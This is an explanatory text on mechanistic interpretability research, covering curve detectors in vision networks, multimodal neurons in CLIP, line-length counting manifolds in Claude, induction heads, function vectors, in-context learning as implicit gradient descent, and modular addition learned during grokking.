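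Ten neurons in the layer mixed3b respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Olah and colleagues found that their main inputs are line detectors and simpler curve detectors. In the 5-by-5 grid of weights connecting a simple curve detector to a full one of the same orientation, the large positive weights lie along an arc, and the weights around it are small or negative. Each weight on the arc raises the full detector's activation if a short piece of curve at a suitable angle appears at that spot, so the activation is highest when the pieces line up into a longer curve. The weights from simple curve detectors of the opposite orientation are negative along the arc.

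For a curve detector with a different orientation, the grids are much the same but rotated. Rohin Shah of DeepMind, who summarised the work in the Alignment Newsletter, estimates that this symmetry cuts the amount one has to understand by a factor of about 50. In his summary, Gabor filters, which respond to edges at particular angles, feed rudimentary line detectors. These feed the detectors for lines and simple curves, which in turn feed the ten curve neurons.

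### Checking that the neurons detect curves

This reading of the weights relies on the labels "simple curve" and "curve" being right. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested the labels in *Curve Detectors* by studying how the neurons respond to images. For one of the ten neurons, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the neuron's activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves in a clearly different orientation, and images with no curve. The images that activated the neuron strongly were reliably curves.

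The neuron is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly. Curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of its average output. The researchers attribute part of the remainder to labelling errors, because they traced the activations back to the previous layer and found faint curves in many images that Cammarata had marked as having none. This explanation is plausible, but it uses the network's own connections to correct labels that were meant to test the network.

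Drawn curves avoid the labelling problem. Some simple drawings raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average, and changes of colour or brightness made little difference. Sharp angles activated it less, but the activation grew as the researchers rounded the corner. When they gradually rotated a photograph of a curve, one detector's activation fell as the next one's rose. The detectors are also fragile, since barely perceptible changes in a drawing's orientation or curvature could move an activation by several standard deviations.

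The most demanding test was to build the circuit by hand. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) wrote weights to follow the algorithm they had inferred from InceptionV1. The resulting neurons responded to drawn curves of various radii and orientations approximately as the original neurons did. The hand-built circuit has around 50,000 parameters. According to the Alignment Newsletter, the circuit's author set them without looking at the original network, and the artificial detectors, unlike the originals, were not robust to colours and textures.

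The test therefore confirms that the described algorithm is enough to detect clean curves. But the description is incomplete, because some of the many small weights that the researchers left out must help the natural neurons cope with real photographs.

### Ten detectors or one continuous curve

*Curve Detectors* reports two large gaps in the range of orientations the ten neurons cover. Neurons that respond to curves in two orientations help fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors in the gaps between the known ones.

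If more detectors keep turning up between the known ones, the network may be representing orientation as a continuous quantity. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the curve neurons all read from a single manifold, a smooth curved set of points in activation space where nearby points represent similar curves. Its method resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it selects small blocks of directions instead of single directions and lets the activation take any position within a block. On artificial data with known hidden shapes, the blocks recovered 93–97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

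A circle is enough to show how several neurons can read from one manifold. Suppose a layer represents a curve at angle θ by the point (cos θ, sin θ). A neuron with the weights (cos φ, sin φ) then receives

cos θ cos φ + sin θ sin φ = cos(θ − φ)

which is largest when θ = φ. Ten neurons with ten values of φ sample the same circle at ten places, and a curve at 18° activates the neurons for 0° and 36° equally. One could add an eleventh neuron without adding any information. The manifold in InceptionV1 has further components besides this circle, and components of that kind can make each neuron respond to a narrower range of angles.

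The network also combines curves into shapes. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) examined an AlexNet filter that appears to detect concentric circles, removing the weights that the filter did not need to respond to chosen images. The filter relied on separate sets of weights for arcs at different rotations, but on the same set for arcs of different sizes at the same rotation. This supports the idea that the network assembles the circle from arcs.

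### Windows above and wheels below

The car detector in layer mixed4c of InceptionV1 uses the same principle with larger parts. It receives strong input from detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels in the previous layer. Olah and colleagues found that windows raise the car detector's activation at the top of the area it covers and lower it at the bottom. Wheels have the opposite effect.

The earlier toy car unit, which has a bias of −1.5, can show the effect of such weights if it also subtracts 1 for each part in the wrong place.

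| Picture | Windows | Wheels | Weighted sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright car | top | bottom | 2 | 0.5 |
| Upside-down car | bottom | top | −2 | 0 |
| Both parts at the top | top | top | 0 | 0 |

This unit responds only to the upright car because its weights encode how the parts are arranged. If it only counted parts, it would respond equally to all three pictures.

A fixed arrangement of parts suits cars better than dogs, because dogs may face either way. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 handles left-facing and right-facing dog heads in two mirrored pathways over several layers. The pathways inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to the output of either. Within each pathway, neurons that detect a head with a neck respond only if the head is on the correct side. The researchers were somewhat surprised that training had not produced a cruder detector for any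 jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They identified this circuit by reading the weights, and left testing it by editing those weights to later work.

### One concept in several media

An upright car and a sketch of a car share some lines, but the printed word "car" shares none with either. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, has one part that processes images and another that processes text. Training brings the output for an image close to the output for its caption.

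Goh and colleagues, whose work the Alignment Newsletter summarises, found that some neurons on CLIP's image side respond to a subject in several forms. One responds to photographs and sketches of Spider-Man and to pictures of the word "spider". Another responds to written thanks in English, French, German and Spanish. Unlike the cat and car neuron, each of these responds to depictions with an obvious shared subject. CLIP can also often tell that a photograph comes from San Francisco, but the researchers found no neuron for the city and no combination of neurons for it, such as "California" plus "city".

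Because these neurons also respond to writing, a label can change how CLIP classifies an object. When the researchers taped a paper label reading "iPod" to an apple, CLIP classified the picture as an iPod with near certainty. Shah warned at the time against concluding that CLIP had mistaken the apple for an iPod, since the test allowed only one category for a picture that contained both the fruit and the word. He later reported that better-worded category descriptions greatly reduced such errors. The original test therefore showed that writing can strongly affect CLIP's choice of category, but not that CLIP lacked information about the apple.

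More recent work traces circuits, or groups of features, in CLIP. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) tests a circuit by keeping its features, replacing all the others with noise, and then restoring the others in order of how active they were. When the share of features retained rose from 3% to 4%, the model went from recovering 50% of its original output score to recovering 98%. Three control conditions recovered between 22% and 24% with 4% of features retained. When the researchers substituted randomly chosen features for the circuit, the score stayed near its minimum however many others they restored. The circuit's features are therefore hard to replace, but the jump shows that they also rely on a few strongly active features outside the circuit.

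### Faces in text and code

A language model can process pictures written as text, such as ASCII art, which is made of typed characters, and SVG, a code that describes shapes by their coordinates. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports features in several Claude models that respond to the same object in different media. One is active for the eyes of an ASCII face, the eyes of an SVG face and descriptions of eyes in several languages. The researchers removed all comments that might have named the parts.

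Whether a shape activates the feature depends on what comes before it. An "@" sign activates the feature only after earlier lines have outlined a head, and an SVG circle does so only after a larger circle for the face. When the researchers moved the eyes to the beginning of the drawing, the activation disappeared. This fits how a language model reads, since no position can draw on later tokens. A person looking at the finished picture would recognise the eyes equally easily in either version of the code.

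Context can also make a feature respond to the wrong part of a drawing. In the SVG code for a drawing of a dog, a feature for mouths responded most strongly to part of the muzzle. After the researchers moved the code for the mouth and tail curves away from the code for the eyes, the feature responded most strongly to the dog's red collar. They compare this to people seeing faces in clouds. They do not know whether the collar's shape or its position was responsible.

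To test whether such features can also change what a model draws, the researchers gave a base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the code for a smiling face and asked for a similar one. Subtracting a "say smile" feature produced a frown, and subtracting less of it produced a straight mouth. Adding a "say cat" feature gave the face ears, whiskers and a muzzle. Features that promote a word in the output worked better than features that only respond to a concept in the input. The steering results therefore show that concepts from prose can guide a drawing, but they provide less evidence about the features involved in recognising one. Anthropic presents these findings as preliminary, and its researchers have not traced how characters and coordinates activate the shared features.

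### Which properties belong together

Detecting the right parts is not enough if the network loses track of how they go together. Suppose it represents a scene by adding one vector for each property. A red square and a blue circle give

red + square + blue + circle

and so do a blue square and a red circle. No later layer could tell the two scenes apart. Keeping track of which properties belong to the same object is known as binding. The car detector avoids the problem because its parts have to fall inside one small window, but this does not help with comparing objects at opposite ends of a picture.

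Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, studied such comparisons in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process each patch much as a language model processes a token. They took models, including CLIP, that were already trained on large image collections and further trained them to judge whether two objects were the same or different. Many of these models developed a perceptual stage, in which they gathered the colour and shape of each object, followed by a relational stage in later layers, in which they compared the two objects.

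The researchers used interventions to check that the first stage stores colour and shape separately, so that either can be changed without altering the other. If a network instead stored "red square" as a code unrelated to its codes for "red" and "square", a comparison it had learned on familiar objects might fail on new combinations of colour and shape. Lepori and colleagues found that a failure in either stage could stop a model from learning a solution that generalised. Two models with the same poor score may therefore need different fixes, one to how it represents objects and the other to how it compares them.

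A model that describes a scene in words also has to connect each property to its object. Assouel and colleagues (2025) found in *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* that vision-language models, which take images as well as text, do this with indices that stand for an object's position, whatever the object is. Suppose the picture shows a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the description so far is "a red square and a". The model retrieves the index of the object already mentioned, selects the index of the other one, and uses it to retrieve "blue" and "circle".

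Assouel and colleagues traced binding errors to failures in this mechanism. Such a failure could produce a wrong answer even when every colour and shape detector works. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a head looks up a colour by comparing the selected index with the indices of two objects. If the matches score 2 and 0, the correct object receives 88% of the attention. If the two indices are nearly alike and the scores are 2 and 1.8, it receives only 55%, and much of the retrieved colour comes from the other object. The model may then report a blue square in a picture that contains a red square and a blue circle, and probes for "blue" or "square" would not reveal the error.

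### Sensing the end of a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, and determine whether the next word will fit. Its input is a sequence of tokens of varying lengths, with no picture of the page. The model still adapted to widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line it was predicting breaks in the right places with high probability.

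The counting begins with several attention heads in the first layer. Each head attends to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. It uses this pattern to make a rough estimate of the count, based on an average of about four characters per token, and corrects the estimate if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average. Five of these heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. Including the next layer's heads brings the total to 11 heads and raises the R² to 0.97.

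Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages followed a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95% of their variation. Despite the curvature, a linear probe can read the count from the residual stream after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985. Ten dictionary features cover the curve in overlapping stretches, much as the curve neurons cover the orientations. The curve is a compromise between giving each count its own dimension, which would take 150 dimensions, and spacing the counts widely enough along a single line, which would require very large activations at one end.

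The curve also makes it possible to compare the count with the line width. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model gives each character 2° on a circle. A count of 42 is then at 84° and a width of 50 at 100°. A head that turns the count forward by 10°, or five characters, and measures the match by the cosine of the remaining angle gets these results:

| Characters so far | Angle after turning | Angle of the width | Match |
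|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50° | 100° | 0.64 |
| 42 | 94° | 100° | 0.995 |
| 45 | 100° | 100° | 1 |
| 50 | 110° | 100° | 0.985 |

The match is greatest five characters before the limit, for any width. If the count and the width were single numbers, their product would rise steadily along the line instead of peaking near the end. A plain circle is not ideal, because in this example the matches near the limit are almost equal. The extra twists of the real curve separate neighbouring counts more clearly.

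Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that perform such a turn. These heads attend to the previous line break when the number of characters in the current line is a little below the line width. One head alone would respond similarly to 5 and to 17 remaining characters, so the model combines about three heads with different offsets. Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the likely next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it does not.

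The interventions support this account. In one prompt, the current line had 42 characters and the limit was 50, so there was no room for the continuation "aluminum", which takes ten characters with its space and full stop. Changing only the six-dimensional representation of the count changed whether the model broke the line. Removing that representation had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. How the model combines the lengths of earlier lines into a single limit remains unexplained. The experiments measured where the model breaks lines and did not test whether it can report the count.

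Other models share only part of the mechanism. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in three open models on tasks such as tracking the depth of nested brackets and the position in a table. They found such curves when the model could compute the quantity from the tokens themselves. When the model had to combine information across positions or extract it from meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent form. Qwen3-4B also turned one curve towards another 4 to 10 times more strongly than the other models did. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a study of line breaks in open models, found that size alone does not determine how well a model performs the task.

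### Likeness to human vision

Some of these detectors resemble neurons in animal brains. Many vision networks learn edge filters like those in the primary visual cortex, and *Curve Detectors* mentions a neuron in a macaque's visual cortex that seems to respond most strongly to circles with short lines sticking out, a quirk the curve neurons share. Gurnee and colleagues compare their counting features to place cells, which are active when an animal is in a particular location.

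Such resemblances can arise without similar mechanisms overall. Fel and colleagues recall that Olshausen and Field showed in 1996 that a program trained only to describe natural images with few active units also develops edge filters like those in the cortex. The images themselves may therefore explain this part of the resemblance.

In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues tested convolutional networks on pictures that combined the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The networks mostly classified the pictures by texture, while people classified them by shape. Burgert and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that forcing a choice between conflicting cues misrepresents what the networks rely on. They removed shape, texture or colour information separately and found that convolutional networks rely mainly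 on local shape, though newer architectures and training methods reduce this reliance. Curve detectors supply local shape, so a network can have them and still make little use of an object's overall outline.

Illusions offer another way to compare models with people, but a model may give the human answer only because it recognises a famous type of picture. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) altered well-known illusions so that the apparent difference was real, for example by drawing circles of different sizes. Many vision-language models of the time still described the pictures as illusions. Their answers to the original illusions are therefore poor evidence that they see them the way people do.

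Once researchers have traced a mechanism, they can use it to design an illusion for the model instead of borrowing one from psychology. Gurnee and colleagues inserted character sequences such as "@@" into a line. The heads that track line length normally attend to the previous line break, but some of these sequences drew their attention away from it, and the model then wrongly predicted where the line should end. In listings of code changes, "@@" is a separator, which may explain why these heads respond to it. The error resembles a human illusion in that a misleading cue distorts a judgement of length.

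## Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model that reads "hot: cold, tall: short, early:" may well continue with "late". The prompt doesn't mention opposites, so only the two examples indicate the task. In-context learning means doing a new task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. The examples affect only the activations, so their effect ends with the prompt, unlike what the network learns in training.

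Researchers measure this ability in two ways, which accounts for some of their disagreement about its mechanism. Few-shot accuracy is the share of new cases that a model gets right after seeing a few examples of a task. The other measure compares how well the model predicts tokens early and late in ordinary text, so it requires no task. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the second measure, comparing the average loss at the 50th token with that at the 500th. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. In the models with more than one layer, the difference settled at about 0.4, which means the correct token was about 1.5 times as probable at the later position, on a geometric average. Some of that gain may come from repeated names and phrases, and have little to do with tasks like giving a word's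 opposite.

### How an induction head continues a pattern

An induction head completes the sequence "A B … A" with B. In the text "Mrs Dursley and Mr Potter saw Mrs", A is "Mrs" and B is "Dursley". (Real models may split a name like "Dursley" into several tokens, which changes nothing essential.) Two heads in different layers do the work:

1. At "Dursley", a previous-token head attends one position back and writes into the residual stream that the token before was "Mrs".
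2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head forms a query from the current token. Its keys depend on what the earlier head wrote, so the query matches the key at "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" from that position to the current one, which raises the score of "Dursley" as the next token.

With invented match scores, the second "Mrs" distributes its attention as follows.

| Token | Preceded by | Match with "Mrs" | Share of attention |
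|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs | – | 0 | 1.6% |
| Dursley | Mrs | 4 | 88% |
| and | Dursley | 0 | 1.6% |
| Mr | and | 0 | 1.6% |
| Potter | Mr | 1 | 4.4% |
| saw | Potter | 0 | 1.6% |
| Mrs | saw | 0 | 1.6% |

"Potter" gets a little attention because "Mr", the token before it, resembles "Mrs". The first "Mrs" gets almost none, even though it matches the current token, because each key describes the preceding token. An ordinary one-layer transformer cannot do this because no earlier head has added information about the preceding token to the stream. Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence of a different route in GPT-2, where the earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes its position to the induction head, which then attends to the next position.

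The rule does not depend on what A and B are, so Olsson and colleagues tested for induction heads using a sequence of random tokens repeated in the same order. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's score. Such a head can also mislead the model. Models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the opening of *Harry Potter* after they acquired induction heads, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

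Learning a task takes more than copying names, but an induction head may also match things that are only similar. In a model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that passed the random-token test and also helped with translation. As the model translated a sentence into French or German, the head attended to the word in the earlier version that was to be translated next. Another head matched lines by category instead of by word.

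### Where the 2022 evidence was causal

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They studied 34 models and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. They were less confident in their evidence for larger models.

| Claim about induction heads | Small models with attention only | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
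|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the improvement in prediction between the 50th and 500th tokens. The result is harder to interpret in models with MLP layers, because removing a head also disrupts whatever those layers do with its output. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their full-scale models.

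They also changed the architecture so that a head could mix the previous token's key into the current one:

new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Training sets s, a number between 0 and 1, for each head. This makes induction possible in a single layer. With this change, one-layer models, which otherwise show little in-context learning, developed it, and deeper models developed it earlier in training. The experiment is good evidence that induction is the minimum needed for a large gain in in-context learning. Larger models could still use other mechanisms too.

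For large models, the main evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning was that the heads appeared in the same short stretch of training in which in-context learning improved. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that both changes could have a common cause, because the models may have learned at that point to combine attention heads across layers in general. That would produce induction heads along with other mechanisms.

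### A task as a single vector

An induction head that only copies can't finish the list of opposites, because "late" isn't in the prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the part of the model's activity that carries the task itself. Their procedure is a form of activation patching that uses averages:

1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate one task, and average each attention head's output at the last token.
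2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that a prompt might begin "hot: short, tall: cold", and run the model again.
3. During the shuffled run, replace one head's output with its average from the first step, and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, and select the heads with the largest average effect.

The function vector for a task is the sum of the selected heads' average outputs on that task. Todd and colleagues selected 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They then added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers, at the last token of new prompts.

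| Model and prompt | Accuracy without the vector | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These are averages over six tasks, including antonyms, plurals and capital cities. The researchers counted only questions that the model answered correctly after ten real examples, so 57.5% is the share of those correct answers that the vector restored. On 34 other tasks, the figure for GPT-J without examples was 46.1%.

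The vector also works in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed sentences about what a word means, it almost never gave the word's opposite. Adding the antonym vector made it do so 55.2% of the time. With the vector for translation into French, GPT-J completed "The word 'daily' means" with "tous les jours".

A function vector can do more than make a certain kind of answer more likely. Decoded directly into words, the vector for capital cities gives Moscow, Bangkok and Paris. To test whether favouring such words explains the vectors' effect, Todd and colleagues built substitutes that favoured the same 100 words in the same proportions. For capitals, accuracy without examples fell from 83.2% to 58.1%, so a list of likely answers explains much of the effect. For antonyms it fell from 48.2% to 4.8%, so that vector must contain something more. Function vectors also have little effect when added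 in the last layers, which suggests that later parts of the network have to respond to them. The vector selects the task, but this experiment did not trace the mechanism that then finds the opposite of "early".

GPT-J was right 39.1% of the time after examples with shuffled, wrong answers and 5.5% of the time with no examples, so even wrong answers must give it useful information, such as that each answer is a capital city. Yang, Cho and Inoue, in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, distinguish task recognition, which concerns the set of possible answers, from task learning, which concerns how inputs map to them.

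The choice of heads makes a large difference. When Todd and colleagues added the average of the whole residual stream at one layer instead of the selected heads' outputs, GPT-J's accuracy without examples was only 9.5%. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) contrasts function vectors with task vectors, which researchers take from the whole residual stream. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) finds candidate heads without the patching search. It ranks each head by how much its output on task prompts differs from its average on ordinary text, and treats that difference as the head's part of the function vector.

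### Which heads few-shot learning depends on

Induction heads and function-vector heads had both been proposed as explanations for in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each head an induction score, based on its attention in repeated random sequences, and a function-vector score, based on Todd and colleagues' patching test, then selected the top 2% of heads on each score.

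In seven of the models, none of the leading induction heads were also leading function-vector heads, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But in most of the models, the leading function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the leading induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors. An experiment that removes induction heads is therefore likely to remove some function-vector behaviour too.

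Yin and Steinhardt corrected for this by leaving the top 2% of one kind in place while removing heads of the other kind. They removed heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still hurt it substantially, and the gap widened with model size. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

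Olsson and colleagues' loss comparison gave a different result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the improvement in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens more than removing function-vector heads did, although this difference shrank in larger models. Both results make sense if induction heads mainly help with repeated text and function-vector heads mainly help with tasks demonstrated in the prompt. Much of the conflict with the 2022 work therefore comes from using the same name for two different measures.

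Other evidence seems to favour induction heads. Crosbie and Shutova, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed a small number of them from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern recognition fell by up to about 32%, to near chance. On language tasks, the models then did little better with examples in the prompt than without them. Yin and Steinhardt also saw some loss when they removed induction heads without the correction, and they attribute most of it to heads that do both jobs. That explanation is plausible for Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B too, but Yin and Steinhardt did not rerun the experiment on those models, and nobody has yet checked it.

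The comparison favors function-vector heads because their score already measures a head's effect on few-shot prompts, while the induction score measures attention to random tokens, which is further from the ability being tested. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this advantage by testing accuracy on tasks they had not used for the scores. Function-vector heads may also rely on induction heads, which tend to be in slightly earlier layers. If so, removing the induction heads should have hurt accuracy, but it hardly did. Other heads may have compensated, as they do in the circuit that picks out the indirect object. Many function-vector heads also begin training as induction heads, so induction could matter for how function-vector heads develop even if the finished model barely depends on it.

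According to Sawant and Krejčí's 2026 review of the field, the older view that induction heads are fundamental to in-context learning is still widely held. This view fits the loss comparison better than it fits the results on few-shot accuracy.

### Gradient descent inside the forward pass

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposed that attention layers can learn from the examples in a prompt by gradient descent, the small error-reducing steps used in training, with activations taking the place of weights. Neither kind of head obviously learns this way.

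The idea is easiest to see with numbers. Let the prompt contain N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a new input x, and let the task be to predict y with a rule of the form y = wx. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent at learning rate η on the average squared error (halved, for convenience) gives

w = (η / N) Σ yᵢxᵢ

so the prediction for the new input is

wx = Σ yᵢ × (η / N) xᵢx

The softmax step in an attention head turns match scores into weights that add up to 1. Without that step, the head outputs a sum of values, each multiplied by the match between its key and the query. If the values are the yᵢ, the keys are the xᵢ and the query is x times η/N, the head computes the same sum as gradient descent. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input 3 and η = 0.4, gradient descent gives w = 2 and predicts 6. The head multiplies the two values by 0.6 and 1.2, so its output is 0.6 × 2 + 1.2 ×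 4, which is also 6.

The two weights in this example add up to 1.8. In an ordinary attention head, softmax makes the weights add up to 1, so a mixture of 2 and 4 could never exceed 4. The proof by von Oswald and colleagues therefore assumes linear attention, which has no softmax. It also assumes that each token contains both an input and its answer, that the task is linear regression with squared error, and that either the new input does not count as an example or the rule starts close to zero.

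The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether training finds them. To test this, the researchers trained a linear attention layer on many regression problems, mostly with ten inputs and ten examples each. Its predictions matched one step of gradient descent almost perfectly, and so did its weights, apart from irrelevant rescaling. Models with more layers learned a correction that improved on plain gradient descent. The researchers also found evidence that when inputs and answers come as separate tokens, the early layers combine them into the form the construction needs.

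They suggested that language models learn from prompts in a similar way, but expected their results to explain only a limited part of a complex process. Language models use softmax attention and are trained on text rather than regression problems. In a 2024 position paper, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi questioned whether pretrained transformers learn in context by gradient descent at all. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) states that most of the constructions leave out the training phase and that plain self-attention may not suit in-context learning in general tasks.

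The construction adds up the contributions of the examples, so reordering them should leave the answer unchanged. Researchers can check this in a pretrained model. If the order affects the answer, the model must be doing something other than this sum, or at least something in addition to it.

### The prompt as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, drop most of these assumptions and prove something different. They consider an attention layer followed by an MLP layer whose first matrix is W. For a given token, let a be the attention layer's output without the prompt and a′ its output with the prompt. They define a change to the matrix:

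ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Then (W + ΔW)a = Wa′, so the MLP layer's changed weights give exactly the same result without the prompt as the original weights give with it. Every row of ΔW is a multiple of a, so ΔW has rank 1, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have.

If W = (2, 3), a = (1, 0) and a′ = (1, 1), the original layer computes Wa′ = 5. The formula gives ΔW = (3, 0), and applying the changed matrix (5, 3) to a also gives 5. For another token with a = (0, 1) and a′ = (1, 1), the output should again be 5, but the changed matrix gives 3. For this token, the formula gives ΔW = (0, 2) instead. In general, the change depends on the token, and no single new set of weights exactly replaces the prompt.

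The theorem requires only that a is not zero. It holds with softmax, and also when a recurrent network replaces attention. A longer version covers many layers and the additions to the residual stream. The theorem also holds for an untrained network with random weights, so the existence of such a change is not evidence that a model has learned from its prompt. For the same reason, a perfect causal-abstraction score on an untrained network was not evidence of an algorithm.

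Dherin and colleagues say that the model never computes the weight change. The equivalence is between outputs, and they contrast it with accounts that trace circuits in the forward pass. They also describe the changes made by successive tokens as steps of gradient descent, but note that any series of additions can be written that way with a suitable choice of loss. The steps become ordinary gradient descent on squared error under assumptions like those of 2022, including linear attention and specially chosen weights.

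Their experiments test whether the changes do anything useful. In a transformer trained on linear regression, they compared the changes implied by the prompt with those made by training the MLP weights on the same examples. The two sets of changes reduced the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. In a one-layer model, they also fitted a single fixed change to as many as 100 inputs, and it approximated the prompt's effect on new inputs too. These results show more than the theorem proves, but they all come from regression and provide little evidence about text.

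Dherin and colleagues also try to connect the mechanisms. In the longer version of the theorem, the prompt's effect includes an added vector as well as a matrix change, and they suggest that adding a function vector acts on the same process. This suggestion rests mostly on a similarity of form. One could test it by computing the added vector in a language model and comparing it with the function vector for the same task. Von Oswald and colleagues had suggested another connection, that induction heads could be a special case of gradient descent in the forward pass.

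### Tasks that these mechanisms do not explain

A function vector is an average over many prompts for the same task, so it cannot contain information specific to one prompt. If a prompt defines an invented word and then contains a question about it, some other part of the network has to carry the definition to the question. Induction heads can retrieve a word that followed an earlier one, but answering many questions about a definition requires more than that word.

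Function vectors also work poorly on tasks that combine selecting a word and transforming it. In one task, Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J lists of words and asked for the past tense of the last verb. With ten examples in the prompt, the model was right 89% of the time. With the task's function vector and no examples, it was right 18% of the time. For the plural of the last noun, accuracy fell from 90% to 28%.

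Adding and subtracting vectors sometimes worked better than putting ten examples in the prompt. To get the capital of the last country in a list, the researchers added the vector for "copy the last item" to the one for "capital of the first country" and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". This gave 60% accuracy, compared with 32% for ten examples. For translating the last word into French, the same method reached only 6%, compared with 45% for ten examples. Nobody has explained why some tasks combine this way and others don't.

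The effect also depends on the model and on which token the vector comes from. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) tried to extract function vectors from different places in the prompt, repeating the selection of heads for each place. The vectors tended to work only when they came from the colon just before an answer. In Google's Gemma 3 models, the researchers could not get function vectors to trigger a task in a prompt without examples.

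## How mechanisms form during training

Training turns a network's random initial weights into the curve detectors, induction heads and other mechanisms that researchers later trace. To follow this process, researchers need to know what to look for in a half-trained network, so they have mostly studied small networks and tasks that can be described exactly. The best-known task is addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock.

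### Addition on a circle

Ten o'clock plus three hours is one o'clock. This is addition modulo 12, in which a sum that passes 12 starts again from 1. One way to compute it is to place the 12 numbers on a circle, 30° apart, and add their angles. Ten is at 300° and three is at 90°. These add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of one.

A network can represent an angle by its cosine and sine, and add two angles with the identities

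cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The cosine and sine are 0.5 and −0.87 for 300°, and 0 and 1 for 90°. The identities give 0.87 and 0.5, the cosine and sine of 30°. The network can then score each possible answer, at angle C, by cos(A + B − C). The correct answer scores 1, but the numbers on either side still score 0.87. A second circle, on which each number is 150° further round than the last, helps to separate the correct answer from its neighbours.

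| Possible answer to 10 + 3 | Score with 30° steps | Score with 150° steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Each column is a wave, and the two waves peak together only at the correct answer. The correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer grows from 0.13 to 1.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) concluded that a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons had learned this algorithm for addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing. The numbers were arbitrary tokens, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

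The trained network uses five circles, and counting through all 113 numbers goes around them 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times respectively. On a single circle with the smallest possible steps, the correct answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. If the network's five circles are weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the number next to it scores about −2.

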